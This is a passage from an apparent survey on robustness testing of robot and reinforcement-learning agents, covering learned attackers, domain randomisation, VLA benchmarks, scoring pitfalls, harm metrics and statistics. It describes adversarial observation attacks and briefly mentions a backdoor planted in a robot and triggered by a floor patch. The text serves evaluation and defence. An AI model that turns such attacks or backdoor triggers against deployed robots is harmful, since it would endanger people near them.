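Retraining the controller against the learned attacker made it much more robust. The researchers continued its training in simulation, with the attacker present 5% of the time and ordinary random disturbances the rest. They kept the attacker's share small because constant attacks can make a robot overly cautious. Newly trained attackers then failed to make the robot fall, both in simulation and on hardware, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. During the hardware test, an operator also pushed the robot.

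Retraining also helped on surfaces that were not part of the attack. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the original controller quickly lost its balance, while the retrained one recovered better. Across four kinds of simulated terrain, retraining slightly increased average joint torque, by at most 0.42 Nm, and the error in following speed commands, by at most 0.008 m/s.

A different search might still find a weakness in the retrained controller. Shi and colleagues did not attack the 208 height readings, which they expect to be vulnerable because there are so many.

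### What random variation can and can't cover

Friction, payload, delay and motor strength differ between a simulator and a real robot. A heavy payload shifts the robot's balance at every step. A worn motor delivers less torque than the policy commands. With a delay of 0.04 seconds, a controller that decides every 0.02 seconds acts on readings two decisions old.

Domain randomisation, the usual remedy, suits lasting changes of this kind because a few numbers describe them. If friction, payload, delay and motor strength could each take ten values, there would be 10,000 combinations, and a simulator that runs thousands of robots at once would soon cover most of them. Sequences of disturbances are much harder to cover. If a robot can be pushed from one of four directions at each of ten moments, there are about a million possible sequences, and with twenty moments there are about a trillion.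 Random draws will almost never produce the few sequences that topple a good controller.

Shi and colleagues trained and tested two walking policies in simulation, one with random pushes of up to 100 N that changed five times a second and one without pushes. The policy trained with pushes withstood larger attacks, but a learned attacker limited to 100 N still made it fall. Retraining that policy against learned attacks further increased the force needed to make it fall, especially on uneven ground.

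Randomisation also protects only against what the designer thinks to vary. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately limited the random pushes in training to directions within 45° of straight ahead or straight behind. The first attacker made the robot fall by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted those pushes, but a second attacker revealed that it was still weak against pushes to the right. It became stronger on both sides only after a second round of retraining.

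None of these attacks weakened the motors. Shi and colleagues mention an earlier attack on the joint torques of a simulated four-legged "ant", but argue that extreme torque failures are uncommon on real robots. Losing a fifth of a motor's strength is a milder and more likely fault, so tests should include it. Faults in carrying out actions may matter even more for VLAs, since *RobustVLA* found that disturbed actions harmed them more than disturbed inputs did.

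Varied training can make a big difference to large models that learn by imitation. In *CogACT2*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compare models on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The randomised version varies the clutter, textures, lighting, table height and wording of the instructions. The table gives the models' success rates.

| Model | Clean training, clean test | Clean training, randomised test | Mixed training, clean test | Mixed training, randomised test |
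|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 77.8% | 1.9% | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 47.9% | 82.7% | 76.8% |
| CogACT2 | 90.4% | 74.0% | 95.9% | 94.8% |

The mixed training added 500 randomised demonstrations per task to the original 50, so the models also had eleven times as much data. But Fast-WAM's success rate rose by 14 percentage points in clean scenes and by 90 in randomised ones, so variety evidently mattered much more than quantity. Like the walking tests, this experiment varied the same things in training and testing, so it doesn't show how the models would perform under kinds of change that were not in their training.

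### Seven ways to disturb a robot arm

LIBERO is the most widely used simulated benchmark for VLAs. It has 40 tasks for a single robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Many models succeed more than 95% of the time. But the test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes, so a model can score well by repeating movements it has memorised.

*LIBERO-Plus* disturbs these tasks in seven ways. The researchers generated 14,000 variants, removed those that all or most models could solve, and balanced the rest, which left 10,030. The table compares OpenVLA-OFT, a strong model from 2025, with CogACT2, which Liang, Luo and colleagues released in November 2026. Both models learned by imitation on the original tasks, and all the results come from simulation.

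| What changes | Tasks | OpenVLA-OFT | CogACT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, direction or distance of the outside camera | 1,599 | 56.4% | 91.1% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 1,550 | 31.9% | 93.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 79.5% | 95.5% |
| Colour, direction, highlights or shadows of the light | 1,142 | 88.7% | 99.6% |
| Texture of the table or surroundings | 1,076 | 93.3% | 99.4% |
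| Image quality, through blur, fog or distortion | 1,601 | 75.8% | 95.9% |
| Extra objects, or a shifted target object | 1,525 | 74.2% | 90.2% |
| All | 10,030 | 69.6% | 94.6% |

A model can score well on a robustness test for the wrong reason. OpenVLA-OFT still did well when its instructions were reworded because it was largely ignoring them. Removing the instruction altogether hardly changed its success on one group of tasks. When asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in a familiar scene, it usually went for the original object, and its success rate fell almost to zero.

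Disturbances also interact. If two disturbances acted independently, the success rate under both would be

s₁ · s₂ / s₀,

where s₀ is the undisturbed success rate and s₁ and s₂ are the rates under each disturbance alone. In the researchers' first round of tests, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1% of the time undisturbed, 59.7% with a moved camera and 76.7% with degraded images. Independence would therefore predict about 47% with both. Across the pairs they tested, with 2,000 trials each, combined disturbances consistently did more harm than this rule predicts. Single-disturbance scores therefore overstate how well a robot will cope when the camera has moved and the light is poor as well. Shi and colleagues' walking robot, which only combined attacks could topple, is a more extreme case.

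The researchers then fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The new demonstrations did not vary the robot's starting pose, and the success rate with a changed pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Similarly, *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports that training on the benchmark's varied data raised its model's camera score from 58.1% to 95.4%. Readers therefore need to know whether a model was trained on the kinds of change in the test.

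### When the objects move

Larger changes to the scene are much harder. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, three VLAs that had learned the LIBERO tasks by imitation. They report that all three scored above 90% on the standard tasks but almost always failed when objects changed places or the task changed. According to the abstract, success rates fell to 0.0%, but π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one of the four task groups when objects moved.

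When they fail, the robots appear to be repeating memorised movements. After the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual position and closed its gripper on nothing. It made almost the same movement when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. One model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when given a single instruction to do both.

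Zhou and colleagues also moved the target object gradually away from its usual place. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once it was more than 0.2 simulator units away, while the newer π0.5 succeeded up to about 0.4. π0.5 therefore depended less on the object's exact position, but it still had no general ability to find the object.

CogACT2 scores 90.2% when *LIBERO-Plus* changes the layout and 32.7% when *LIBERO-PRO* does. Many of the layout changes in *LIBERO-Plus* only add clutter, and when it moves the target, it preserves important relations, such as which bowl is next to the biscuit box. *LIBERO-PRO* moves objects so that the familiar movement no longer works. A claim that a model is robust to layout changes therefore means little unless the tester says what moved and how far.

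### Where the best models stand

Scores on *LIBERO-Plus* rose quickly during 2026. In April, *StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported 79.7% for a simple model with no earlier training on robot data. *StellaVLA* (2026) reached 85.1% in August, and CogACT2 reached 94.6% in November. CogACT2 has 2.4 billion parameters and beats several models with more than 8 billion, so larger networks alone don't explain the progress.

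The models have very different weaknesses, which the totals don't show. All the models in the next table learned the tasks by imitation and were tested in simulation, without having trained on the disturbances.

| Model | Total | Moved camera | Arm's starting pose | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Leap-VLA* (2026) | 69.2% | 77.2% | 68.4% | 53.5% | – |
| StarVLA-α | 79.7% | 52.5% | 64.3% | 97.8% | 79.1% |
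| *ΔWAM* (2026) | 87.8% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 86.8% | 58.4% |
| CogACT2 | 94.6% | 91.1% | 93.0% | 99.6% | 90.2% |

Leap-VLA has by far the lowest total but handles a moved camera better than StarVLA-α and ΔWAM do. Someone installing a robot where people may knock the camera would learn more from the moved-camera column than from the total.

The totals aren't fully comparable either. StarVLA-α's 79.7% is the plain average of its seven scores, but counting every task equally, as *LIBERO-Plus* does, would give 78.0%. ΔWAM's total is too high for its separate scores, which would give only about 83–84% by either method even with a perfect result on degraded images. The total must therefore come from a different mix of tasks or an error.

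On *LIBERO-PRO*, even the best imitation-trained models usually fail when objects are moved or the task is new. CogACT2 succeeds 98.9% of the time with reworded instructions and 87.7% with objects of a different colour or size, but only 32.7% with moved objects and 33.5% with a new task. It scores highest in all four categories among the 12 models Liang, Luo and colleagues list. Several others succeed less than 5% of the time when objects are moved.

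Liang, Luo and colleagues also built a test in which the starting image stays the same and only the instruction changes. CogACT2 always chose correctly between pressing and lifting a stapler, but it stacked three blocks in the requested order 10.8% of the time. There are six possible orders, so a robot that stacked the blocks reliably but chose the order at random would succeed about 17% of the time. Some failures were probably dropped or misplaced blocks, but the result is no evidence that the model reliably follows the requested order.

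### Does reinforcement learning make a VLA more robust?

The most direct comparison shows no gain in robustness from reinforcement learning, even though it gives VLAs practice in recovering from mistakes. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT refined by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task. The refinement raised success on the standard LIBERO tasks from 97.1% to 97.5%, but on *LIBERO-Plus*, RIPT-VLA scored 68.4% and OpenVLA-OFT 69.6%.

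RIPT-VLA did slightly worse than OpenVLA-OFT on six of the seven kinds of disturbance and equally well on the seventh, changed layouts. The largest difference was 2.3 percentage points, which is too small to show that reinforcement learning did harm. RIPT-VLA probably failed to improve because it practised in scenes without the disturbances, on tasks where OpenVLA-OFT already succeeded so often that few failures remained to learn from.

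Reinforcement learning did better with a very different system. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with Qwen3.8-27B, a general reasoning model with 27 billion parameters. At each turn, the model receives camera images, reasons in words and outputs the next position for the robot's hand. Ordinary control software then moves the arm. Training used no demonstrations. The model attempted each task eight times from the same starting position, and training reinforced the successful attempts relative to the others. Its success rate on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%.

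The table compares it with π0.5, which learned from demonstrations, on *LIBERO-PRO*. The table has two sets of figures for π0.5 because Tang and colleagues' figures differ from those of Liang, Luo and colleagues. All the results come from simulation.

| Change | π0.5, as given by Tang and colleagues | π0.5, as given in *CogACT2* | Reasoning model with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 96.9% | 74.4% |
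| New task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 25.3% | 57.4% |
| Objects in different places | 20.8% | 28.2% | 57.5% |
| Reworded instruction | 95.8% | 95.5% | 73.3% |
| Objects that look different | 96.0% | 85.4% | 60.2% |

π0.5 is better as long as the movement it learned is still correct, and the reasoning model is better when the movement has to change. This holds for both sets of figures, although they disagree widely about new tasks. The reasoning model also did better than CogACT2 on new tasks and moved objects, despite a much lower score on the standard tasks.

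Reinforcement learning evidently didn't make the model robust to disturbances in general. Changing the arm's starting pose lowered its score by 36.5 percentage points, to about 38%, while CogACT2 scored 93.0%. On *LIBERO-Plus* as a whole, it scored 12.2 points below its standard score, and π0.5 scored 11.2 points below its own.

The comparison also doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the advantage on new tasks. The two models differ in size, prior training and how they control the arm, and only one reasons before it moves. When Tang and colleagues told that model to reason less, its success on the standard tasks fell from 74.4% to 21.9%. They suggest that the model kept its original ability to understand instructions and learned through practice how to act on them. A fairer experiment would train two copies of the same reasoning model on the same tasks, one from demonstrations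 and one by trial and error, and test both under the same disturbances.

General-purpose models may soon change these results. Tang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra through the same interface as the model they trained. With maximum reasoning, it succeeded on 80.6% of the standard LIBERO tasks, but they did not run it on the disturbed versions.

### Real arms and disturbed cameras

Physical tests of large robot models are much smaller than the simulated ones. Ye and colleagues tested StarVLA-α, a model trained by imitation, on a real Franka arm in familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

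| Task on the real arm | Familiar | Unfamiliar | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an egg of a given colour | 77.1% | 75.0% | Colours or positions |
| Put an egg in a given cell of a carton | 91.3% | 68.8% | Combinations of row and column |
| Sort waste into bins | 87.5% | 85.0% | Objects |
| Average | 85.3% | 76.3% | |

The average success rate fell by nine percentage points, much less than in *LIBERO-PRO*. With eggs in new positions, the robot succeeded 81.9% of the time, slightly more often than in the familiar setting. These changes were probably milder than swapping objects, since the robot still had to pick up an egg from a table. The carton task came closest to being a new task, and it caused the largest drop.

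Tang and colleagues tested their reasoning model on a real two-armed robot that it had not been trained on. They had trained it in simulation on the same two kinds of task, using a different robot. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on the real robot, while the original model, without reinforcement learning, succeeded in none. The trials tested transfer to a new robot, without added disturbances. The method still failed with some objects, such as an air pump that the robot knocked over both times.

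The model is slow, a weakness that tests with stationary objects hardly reveal. On a very fast processor, it reasons for about 4.3 seconds before each movement, and occasionally for more than half a minute. In one real trial, a tennis ball rolled away. If a person reached into the workspace while the arm was moving, the model would not detect the change until its next turn, so a separate safety system would have to stop the arm.

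These physical tests also had no attacker. Someone without access to a robot's software could still put a printed pattern in its view, shine a light into a camera or interfere with a distance sensor. A printed pattern is harder to use than altered pixels because it has to work from different angles and distances and under changing light. The floor patch in Huang, Ye and colleagues' TurtleBot3 test triggered a planted backdoor, so its success rate is little evidence of how a pattern would affect a robot without one.

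A second camera can help a robot model keep working when its view is disturbed. In simulation, *LIBERO-Plus* replaced the outside camera's image with a black frame and left the camera on the robot's wrist working. Three models that had tolerated changed lighting still succeeded in 43–67% of trials, but they almost never succeeded when both images were black. *LIBERO-Plus* also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera. Changed lighting lowered its success rate by 27 percentage points, compared with 11 for the version with both cameras, and moving the outside camera lowered it by 79 points, compared with 37.

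## Which numbers should a robustness report contain?

A robustness report should give the agent's return without disturbance and at every budget tested, a description of the attacks, direct measures of harm such as collisions, and the uncertainty in each figure. Many reports combine these results into one score, which makes agents easy to rank but can hide a collapse in return at large budgets or make an agent that performs poorly even without disturbance look better than it is.

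### One score for many budgets

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) introduced an open-source library for running the same robustness tests on different agents. The researchers tested six agents, with DQN, PPO and SAC each trained on a lunar landing game with eight readings and on a simulated highway with 25. They ran each agent under three gradient attacks and with no attack, and combined these four conditions with eight defence settings. Seven of the settings used a filter that alters the observation before it reaches the policy, and one used no filter. They ran each of the 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 combinations for 120 episodes at each of five attack budgets from 0 to 0.05, for a total of 115,200 episodes.

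Their main score is the *normalised area under the curve*. The tester plots return against ε, measures the area under the line and divides it by the area the agent would have if its clean return never fell:

A = ∫ J(ε) dε ÷ [ε_max · J(0)].

J(ε) is the average return at budget ε, J(0) is the return with no attack and no filter, and the integral runs from 0 to the largest budget, ε_max. A score of 1 means no loss of return on average.

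Suppose an agent earns 100, 95, 80 and 40 at ε = 0, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. Joining the points with straight lines gives three areas:

| Range of ε | Average return | Width | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 97.5 | 0.01 | 0.975 |
| 0.01 to 0.025 | 87.5 | 0.015 | 1.3125 |
| 0.025 to 0.05 | 60 | 0.025 | 1.5 |

The total is about 3.79, and an agent that never dropped below 100 would have an area of 5, so the score is 0.76. That is an average loss of about a quarter, but the agent loses 60% at the largest budget. An agent that earns 100, 73, 73 and 73 also scores 0.76, although it never loses more than 27%. The score also depends on the largest budget tested. If that had been 0.025, the first agent would have scored 0.915.

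A report should therefore print the return at every budget and treat the area as a summary.

### When a bad agent scores above 1

The next table gives some of the scores from Mohan and colleagues. For each agent, it shows the attack that did the most harm without a filter.

| Agent | Attack | No filter | Moving average | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, DQN | FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | −2.018 |
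| Landing, PPO | FGSM | 1.282 | 0.825 | −11.7 |
| Landing, SAC | PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | −0.634 |
| Highway, DQN | FGSM | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.979 |
| Highway, PPO | All three | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | FGSM | 1.002 | 0.541 | 0.153 |

The PPO landing agent apparently did better under attack than without it. It was also the weakest of the three landing agents, with a best average training reward of 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC. Mohan and colleagues don't count its result under attack as robustness. They suggest that small perturbations acted as noise that occasionally helped a poor policy.

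Dividing by a small clean return also makes the score unstable. With a filter that clips unusual readings, the same agent scored about −16.6. A clean return of 122.5 would put its average return at about −2,000, so its clean return in these tests was probably much closer to zero. A negative clean return is a bigger problem, because the score then rises as the agent gets worse. An agent whose return drops from −50 to −100 scores 2.

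Reporting raw returns prevents this confusion, especially when they appear next to the return of a competent agent on the same task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, similarly proposes reporting success rates with and without the disturbance alongside their ratio.

### When an agent scores exactly 1.000

In the published results, the highway PPO agent scored 1.000 under every attack with every filter. Even robust agents rarely score so uniformly. On the same road, the attack detector cut SAC's score to 0.153, so at least one filter could distort observations badly. A simple explanation is that the PPO agent chose the same actions whatever it observed.

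The reward makes this plausible. The default reward code from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the highway simulator, gives up to 0.4 for speed between 20 and 30 m/s and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right, and subtracts 1 for a crash. It then rescales the result so that the worst case is 0 and the best is 1. A car that slows to 20 m/s and does nothing else earns 1/1.5 = 0.67 per step in the left-hand lane and 1.1/1.5 = 0.73 in the right-hand one. If it avoids a crash for 40 steps, its total is between 27 and 29.

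PPO's best average in training was 28.1, compared with only 19.1 for DQN. PPO's score is what such a car would earn in a typical lane. This match is suggestive but proves nothing, partly because the researchers can't have used the default settings throughout. SAC's best average was 163.5, and the default settings allow at most 1 point per step over 40 steps.

A tester can easily check whether an agent uses its observations by replacing them with observations recorded in other episodes. If the return stays the same, the agent isn't using them. It also helps to count how often the agent picks each action and to run a policy that always picks the same action for comparison. Large models need this check too. Rewording the instructions had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, largely because the model ignored them.

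### Filters that do more harm than the attack

Input filters are attractive because they need no retraining. The filters in *RoAd-RL* include a moving average over the last three observations, rounding, added noise, and a detector that replaces suspicious observations with the last one that looked normal.

FGSM alone reduced the DQN landing agent's score to 0.793, and adding the detector reduced it further to −2.018. With the detector, the agent's scores under the three attacks were almost identical (−2.018, −2.019 and −2.027), which suggests that the detector itself caused nearly all of the loss. It may have flagged the craft's own rapid movement as an attack and left the policy acting on old readings.

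Mohan and colleagues describe the moving average as consistently strong, but their results support this only for the landing game. There it raised SAC's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, recovering about 40% of the loss. On the highway, it cut SAC's score from 1.00 to 0.54. One likely reason is delay. If a reading x changes steadily by v per step, the average of the last three readings is

[x + (x − v) + (x − 2v)]/3 = x − v,

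which is one step out of date. With one decision per second, the simulator's default, a car closing in at 5 m/s would see a gap five metres longer than the real one.

The filters' scores are probably also too high, because the software computes each perturbation from the policy alone and the filter then alters it. An attacker who knew about the moving average could hold the same perturbation for three steps, and it would pass through the filter unchanged. A fair test therefore needs an attacker who knows about the filter, as well as a run with the filter and no attack.

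### What return leaves out

Return combines progress and harm, which can change independently. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) tested three filters on a DQN highway agent under FGSM attacks. One filter added random noise. The other two rebuilt each observation from patterns in normal driving, one with a small neural network and the other with principal component analysis. The researchers also tested an average of all three outputs.

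| Condition | Average reward | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 | 3% |
| FGSM | 5.87 | 50% |
| FGSM, noise filter | 6.57 | 25% |
| FGSM, all three filters | 18.38 | 9% |

The noise filter halved the collisions but recovered only 3% of the lost reward. It looks useless if judged by reward alone and fairly good if judged by collisions alone. The combined filter improved both measures, but only against FGSM, with 100 episodes per condition and an attacker unaware of the filters.

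Two agents can earn the same return while doing very different amounts of harm. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* lists default rewards of 10 for completing a trip and −5 for a crash. Counting only these terms, an agent that completes 90% of trips and crashes on the rest averages 8.5 per trip, the same as an agent that completes 85% and stops safely on the rest.

Some harm doesn't affect the return. The Farama Foundation deliberately leaves following distance out of the highway reward because it expects agents to learn to keep their distance in case the car ahead brakes. An agent that follows too closely without crashing therefore loses no reward.

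*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mixture by recording a separate cost for events such as touching a hazard, speeding or leaving the permitted area. In one episode, a PPO agent trained only on reward reached 33 goals by going straight through hazards. An agent trained to limit its cost went around most of them and reached 31. On a task that rewards circling a point, a PPO agent spent a whole episode outside the boundary.

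The return is also unreliable if the report describes the reward inaccurately. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* compared papers with their published code and found that 8 of the 63 papers with readable code contradicted that code on at least one detail, often a reward term. A report should link to the exact version of the code used in the experiments.

### Measuring harm directly

Collisions per kilometre, reported with the share of trips completed, are more informative than collisions per episode, which favour agents that hardly move. Impact speed also matters, since a crash at 15 m/s has nine times the kinetic energy of one at 5 m/s.

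Testers should also report who caused each collision. One workable rule is to blame the agent if it hit something ahead of it, or if it entered another car's path when that car had no time to stop. Under this rule, the agent isn't at fault if it brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it, so testers should count unnecessary hard braking separately.

Near misses are more common than crashes and so provide more data. *Time to collision* measures how close one came:

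time to collision = gap ÷ (speed of rear car − speed of front car).

Time to collision is the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which it is closing, so a car doing 30 m/s that is 20 metres behind one doing 20 m/s has a time to collision of two seconds. The measure is undefined for two cars that are both travelling at 30 m/s only two metres apart, because the gap isn't closing. Reporting the smallest gap in each episode covers that case.

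For walking robots, the equivalent of a collision is a fall, counted per hour of walking. Falls should include any loss of balance that a person interrupts, as in Shi and colleagues' hardware test. For robots that handle objects, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites a benchmark whose measures of safety and stability distinguished policies with similar success rates.

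A robustness report should break down rule violations by type. CARLA counts a car that was already in the junction when the light turned red as a red-light violation, along with one that drove round the red line through the oncoming lane, which is much more alarming. A poor definition can also make a measure useless. Under FullCycle's combined attack, all of DQN's actions counted as "reasonable", yet the agent almost never succeeded.

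*Time to recover* is the time between the end of a disturbance and the agent's return to normal, within a stated tolerance. In the earlier example of a car that drifts from its path, the car was ten centimetres off course with L = 0.9. Once the disturbance stops, the error shrinks by a tenth at each step and falls below one centimetre after 22 steps, or 2.2 seconds. With L = 1.1, the error keeps growing after the disturbance stops, so the car never recovers.

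An average recovery time can mislead if it leaves out the episodes in which the agent never recovers. For example, if one agent recovers within a second in 60% of episodes and crashes in the rest, while another always recovers in three seconds, the first looks better on an average over recoveries alone. The report should therefore give the share of episodes without recovery next to the typical recovery time.

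### What the attacker could do, and how hard it tried

A budget (ε) of 0.05 is hard to interpret until the tester converts it into physical units. By default, the Farama Foundation's code divides distances along the road by five times a car's maximum speed, and speeds by twice that maximum. The maximum is 40 m/s, according to the Farama Foundation's *Kinematics*, so an ε of 0.05 allows errors of up to ten metres in position and 4 m/s in speed. It also allows the reading that records whether a vehicle is present, normally 0 or 1, to take a value such as 0.95, which no real sensor would report.

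The same ε can also mean different things within one study. Mohan and colleagues limited the change to each reading for DQN and PPO, but limited the overall length of the change for SAC. With 25 readings, the per-reading limit allows an overall length of up to ε√25, which is five times the limit for SAC. SAC's perfect highway score is therefore not comparable with DQN's slightly lower one.

Their attacks were also fairly weak. PGD did less harm to the DQN landing agent than FGSM, which is simpler and normally weaker, possibly because PGD took ten steps of ε/10 each and could use the whole budget only if every step went in the same direction. None of the three attacks plans ahead, so the scores are only an upper limit on the agents' worst-case performance.

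One check that takes little compute is to repeat the search from several random starting points and keep the lowest result. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) used five starting points. This check doesn't replace learned attackers, and a report should list how many of them the tester trained and with which settings.

### One network or a training method?

*RoAd-RL* used three random seeds for the 120 episodes at each budget, but the seeds varied only the test episodes, so the results describe one trained network per setting. That is the right approach for deciding whether to deploy that network. It isn't enough for a claim about DQN or SAC in general, because another training run might produce a better or worse network.

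Suppose success rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of σ_run, and results vary between episodes with a standard deviation of σ_ep. With m runs and n test episodes for each, the standard error of the average is

√[σ_run²/m + σ_ep²/(mn)].

If σ_run is 10 percentage points and σ_ep is 40, testing one network for 500 episodes estimates the method's performance with a standard error of 10.2 points. Testing five networks for 100 episodes each reduces the error to 4.8 points. Running more episodes with one network can't bring it below 10. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) tests five trained models for 100 episodes each and correctly calculates the error from the five averages instead of the 500 episodes.

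Worst-case results may vary more between runs than averages do. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, three networks trained with the same method had average success rates of 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6% under attack. Under the most harmful attack setting for each network, the rates were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%.

The number of runs needed depends on the task. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method 20 times and calculated 95% confidence intervals from smaller groups of runs. With two runs, the interval typically extended about 90% of the average in each direction. This fell to 40% with three runs and 22% with five, and further runs narrowed the interval only a little. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from all 20, because the first few runs happened to give similar results.

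Researchers often summarise training runs by the *interquartile mean*, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a simple version that sorts the n results, drops the lowest n/4 and the highest n/4 (each rounded down), and averages the rest. With nine runs, this drops two results at each end, but with three it drops none and equals the ordinary mean.

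A robustness report should list the worst run as well as the interquartile mean. The interquartile mean is useful for comparing training methods because one freak result can't dominate it, but it can also hide failures that matter for safety. If eight runs earn 4,900, 4,850, 4,800, 4,750, 4,700, 4,650, 900 and 400, the interquartile mean is 4,725, even though two of them failed. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that in one set of experiments, typically two of eight runs settled on a poor policy.

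Single episodes can also be much worse than the average. On Walker2d, the Advis agent trained by Andam and colleagues had an interquartile mean of 2,155 under its most harmful attacker, with a standard deviation of 1,463 across episodes.

### How certain is 45 out of 50?

A robot that succeeds in 45 of 50 trials has an observed success rate of 90%, but its true rate could easily be several points higher or lower. The *Wilson interval* gives a plausible range. For an observed rate p in n trials, it is

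[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 45 out of 50, this gives about 79% to 96%. For 9 out of 10, the same observed rate, it gives 60% to 98%, according to *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down near 0% and 100%. After 10 successes in 10 trials it claims no uncertainty at all, while the Wilson interval starts at 72%.

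Small samples are common in robotics. Among the robot-hand papers covered in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, the most common number of tests reported per condition is 10. Of the 89 papers with real-robot experiments, 19 give no number. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes per task for drawing conclusions about a single task.

According to *Physical AI* (2026), testers need about 356 trials per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an agent that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 70% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. They can use fewer trials by starting both agents from the same positions. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that 57 such pairs of trials can reveal a difference of 20 percentage points if the two agents get different results in 30% of pairs. Scoring partial progress also reduces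 the number of trials needed. The survey cites a case in which 18 graded trials established a difference that needed 80 pass-or-fail trials.

These calculations assume independent trials. Fifty trials run in one afternoon with the same badly mounted camera provide less information than 50 independent trials, because they share the same fault. The interval also doesn't account for the quality of the attack. Thousands of episodes against a weak attacker can produce a narrow interval without showing how the agent would perform against a stronger one.

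### The minimum contents of a report

| Item | What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | What the attacker may change and when, and what it knows about the policy and any filter | Comparing tests that allowed different attacks |
| Budget in physical units | The largest errors in metres, metres per second or degrees, with the result at every budget | Taking an unrealistic error for an ordinary one, or hiding a collapse in an average |
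| Search effort | Types of attack, number of attackers, their settings and random restarts | Mistaking a weak attack for a robust agent |
| Nominal performance | Raw return and task success without an attack, with and without any filter, beside a policy that ignores its inputs | Praising a bad or unresponsive agent, or overlooking a harmful filter |
| Tail results | The minimum and CVaR over attackers, and the worst episodes and training runs | Hiding rare failures behind a good average |
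| Harm | Collisions per kilometre with cause and speed, smallest gap, time to collision, falls, and rule violations by type | Accepting more crashes in exchange for more progress |
| Recovery | Time to return to normal, and the share of episodes without recovery | Missing errors that persist or grow after the disturbance ends |
| Uncertainty | Number of training runs and test episodes, raw counts and 95% intervals | Treating a lucky result as a real difference |

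## How much evidence is needed before real use?

The rarer the harm, the more evidence it takes to show that an agent avoids it. If a robot completes about 300 independent trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. Showing that a driverless car causes no more deaths than human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Simulation can replace some of this real testing, but only to the extent that its results match reality. A software update can also make older results less relevant.

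### Do simulator scores predict real ones?

To find out how well simulator scores predict real-world scores, testers run the same policies on the same tasks in a simulator and on a real robot, with matching objects and starting positions. They usually report the *Pearson correlation* r between the two sets of scores. If the scores are plotted against each other, r is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and close to 0 when they have no linear relationship.

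Simulated scores can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. If a simulator adds 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate, r is still 1. Such a simulator is fine for choosing the better of two policies, but a robot that fails 30% of the time would appear to fail 10% of the time.

Many testers also report the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which measures how badly a simulator misorders policies. As *SimFoundry* (2026) defines it, the tester compares each policy with the others that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, and records the largest difference in real scores. MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies.

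| Policy | Real success | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 86% |

Simulator A swaps policies 1 and 2, which differ by only 5 points in reality, so its MMRV is (5 + 5 + 0)/3, or 3.3 points. Simulator B makes the same swap and also ranks policy 3 above policy 1, although they differ by 40 points in reality, so its MMRV is (40 + 5 + 40)/3, or 28.3 points.

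Recent simulators do well on these measures. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four kinds of robot policy, including π0, on three tasks. *PolaRiS* (2025) also found a strong correlation when comparing six real scenes with simulated copies, using 20 real runs per policy in each scene.

Some newer simulators are neural networks. They predict the next camera image from the current one and the robot's action, and the policy then acts on the predicted image. *RoboWorld* (2026) used one to repeat the tests behind RoboArena, a leaderboard of policies tested on real robots. Its ranking of eight policies closely matched RoboArena's and took 100 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor. The match improved with more trials.

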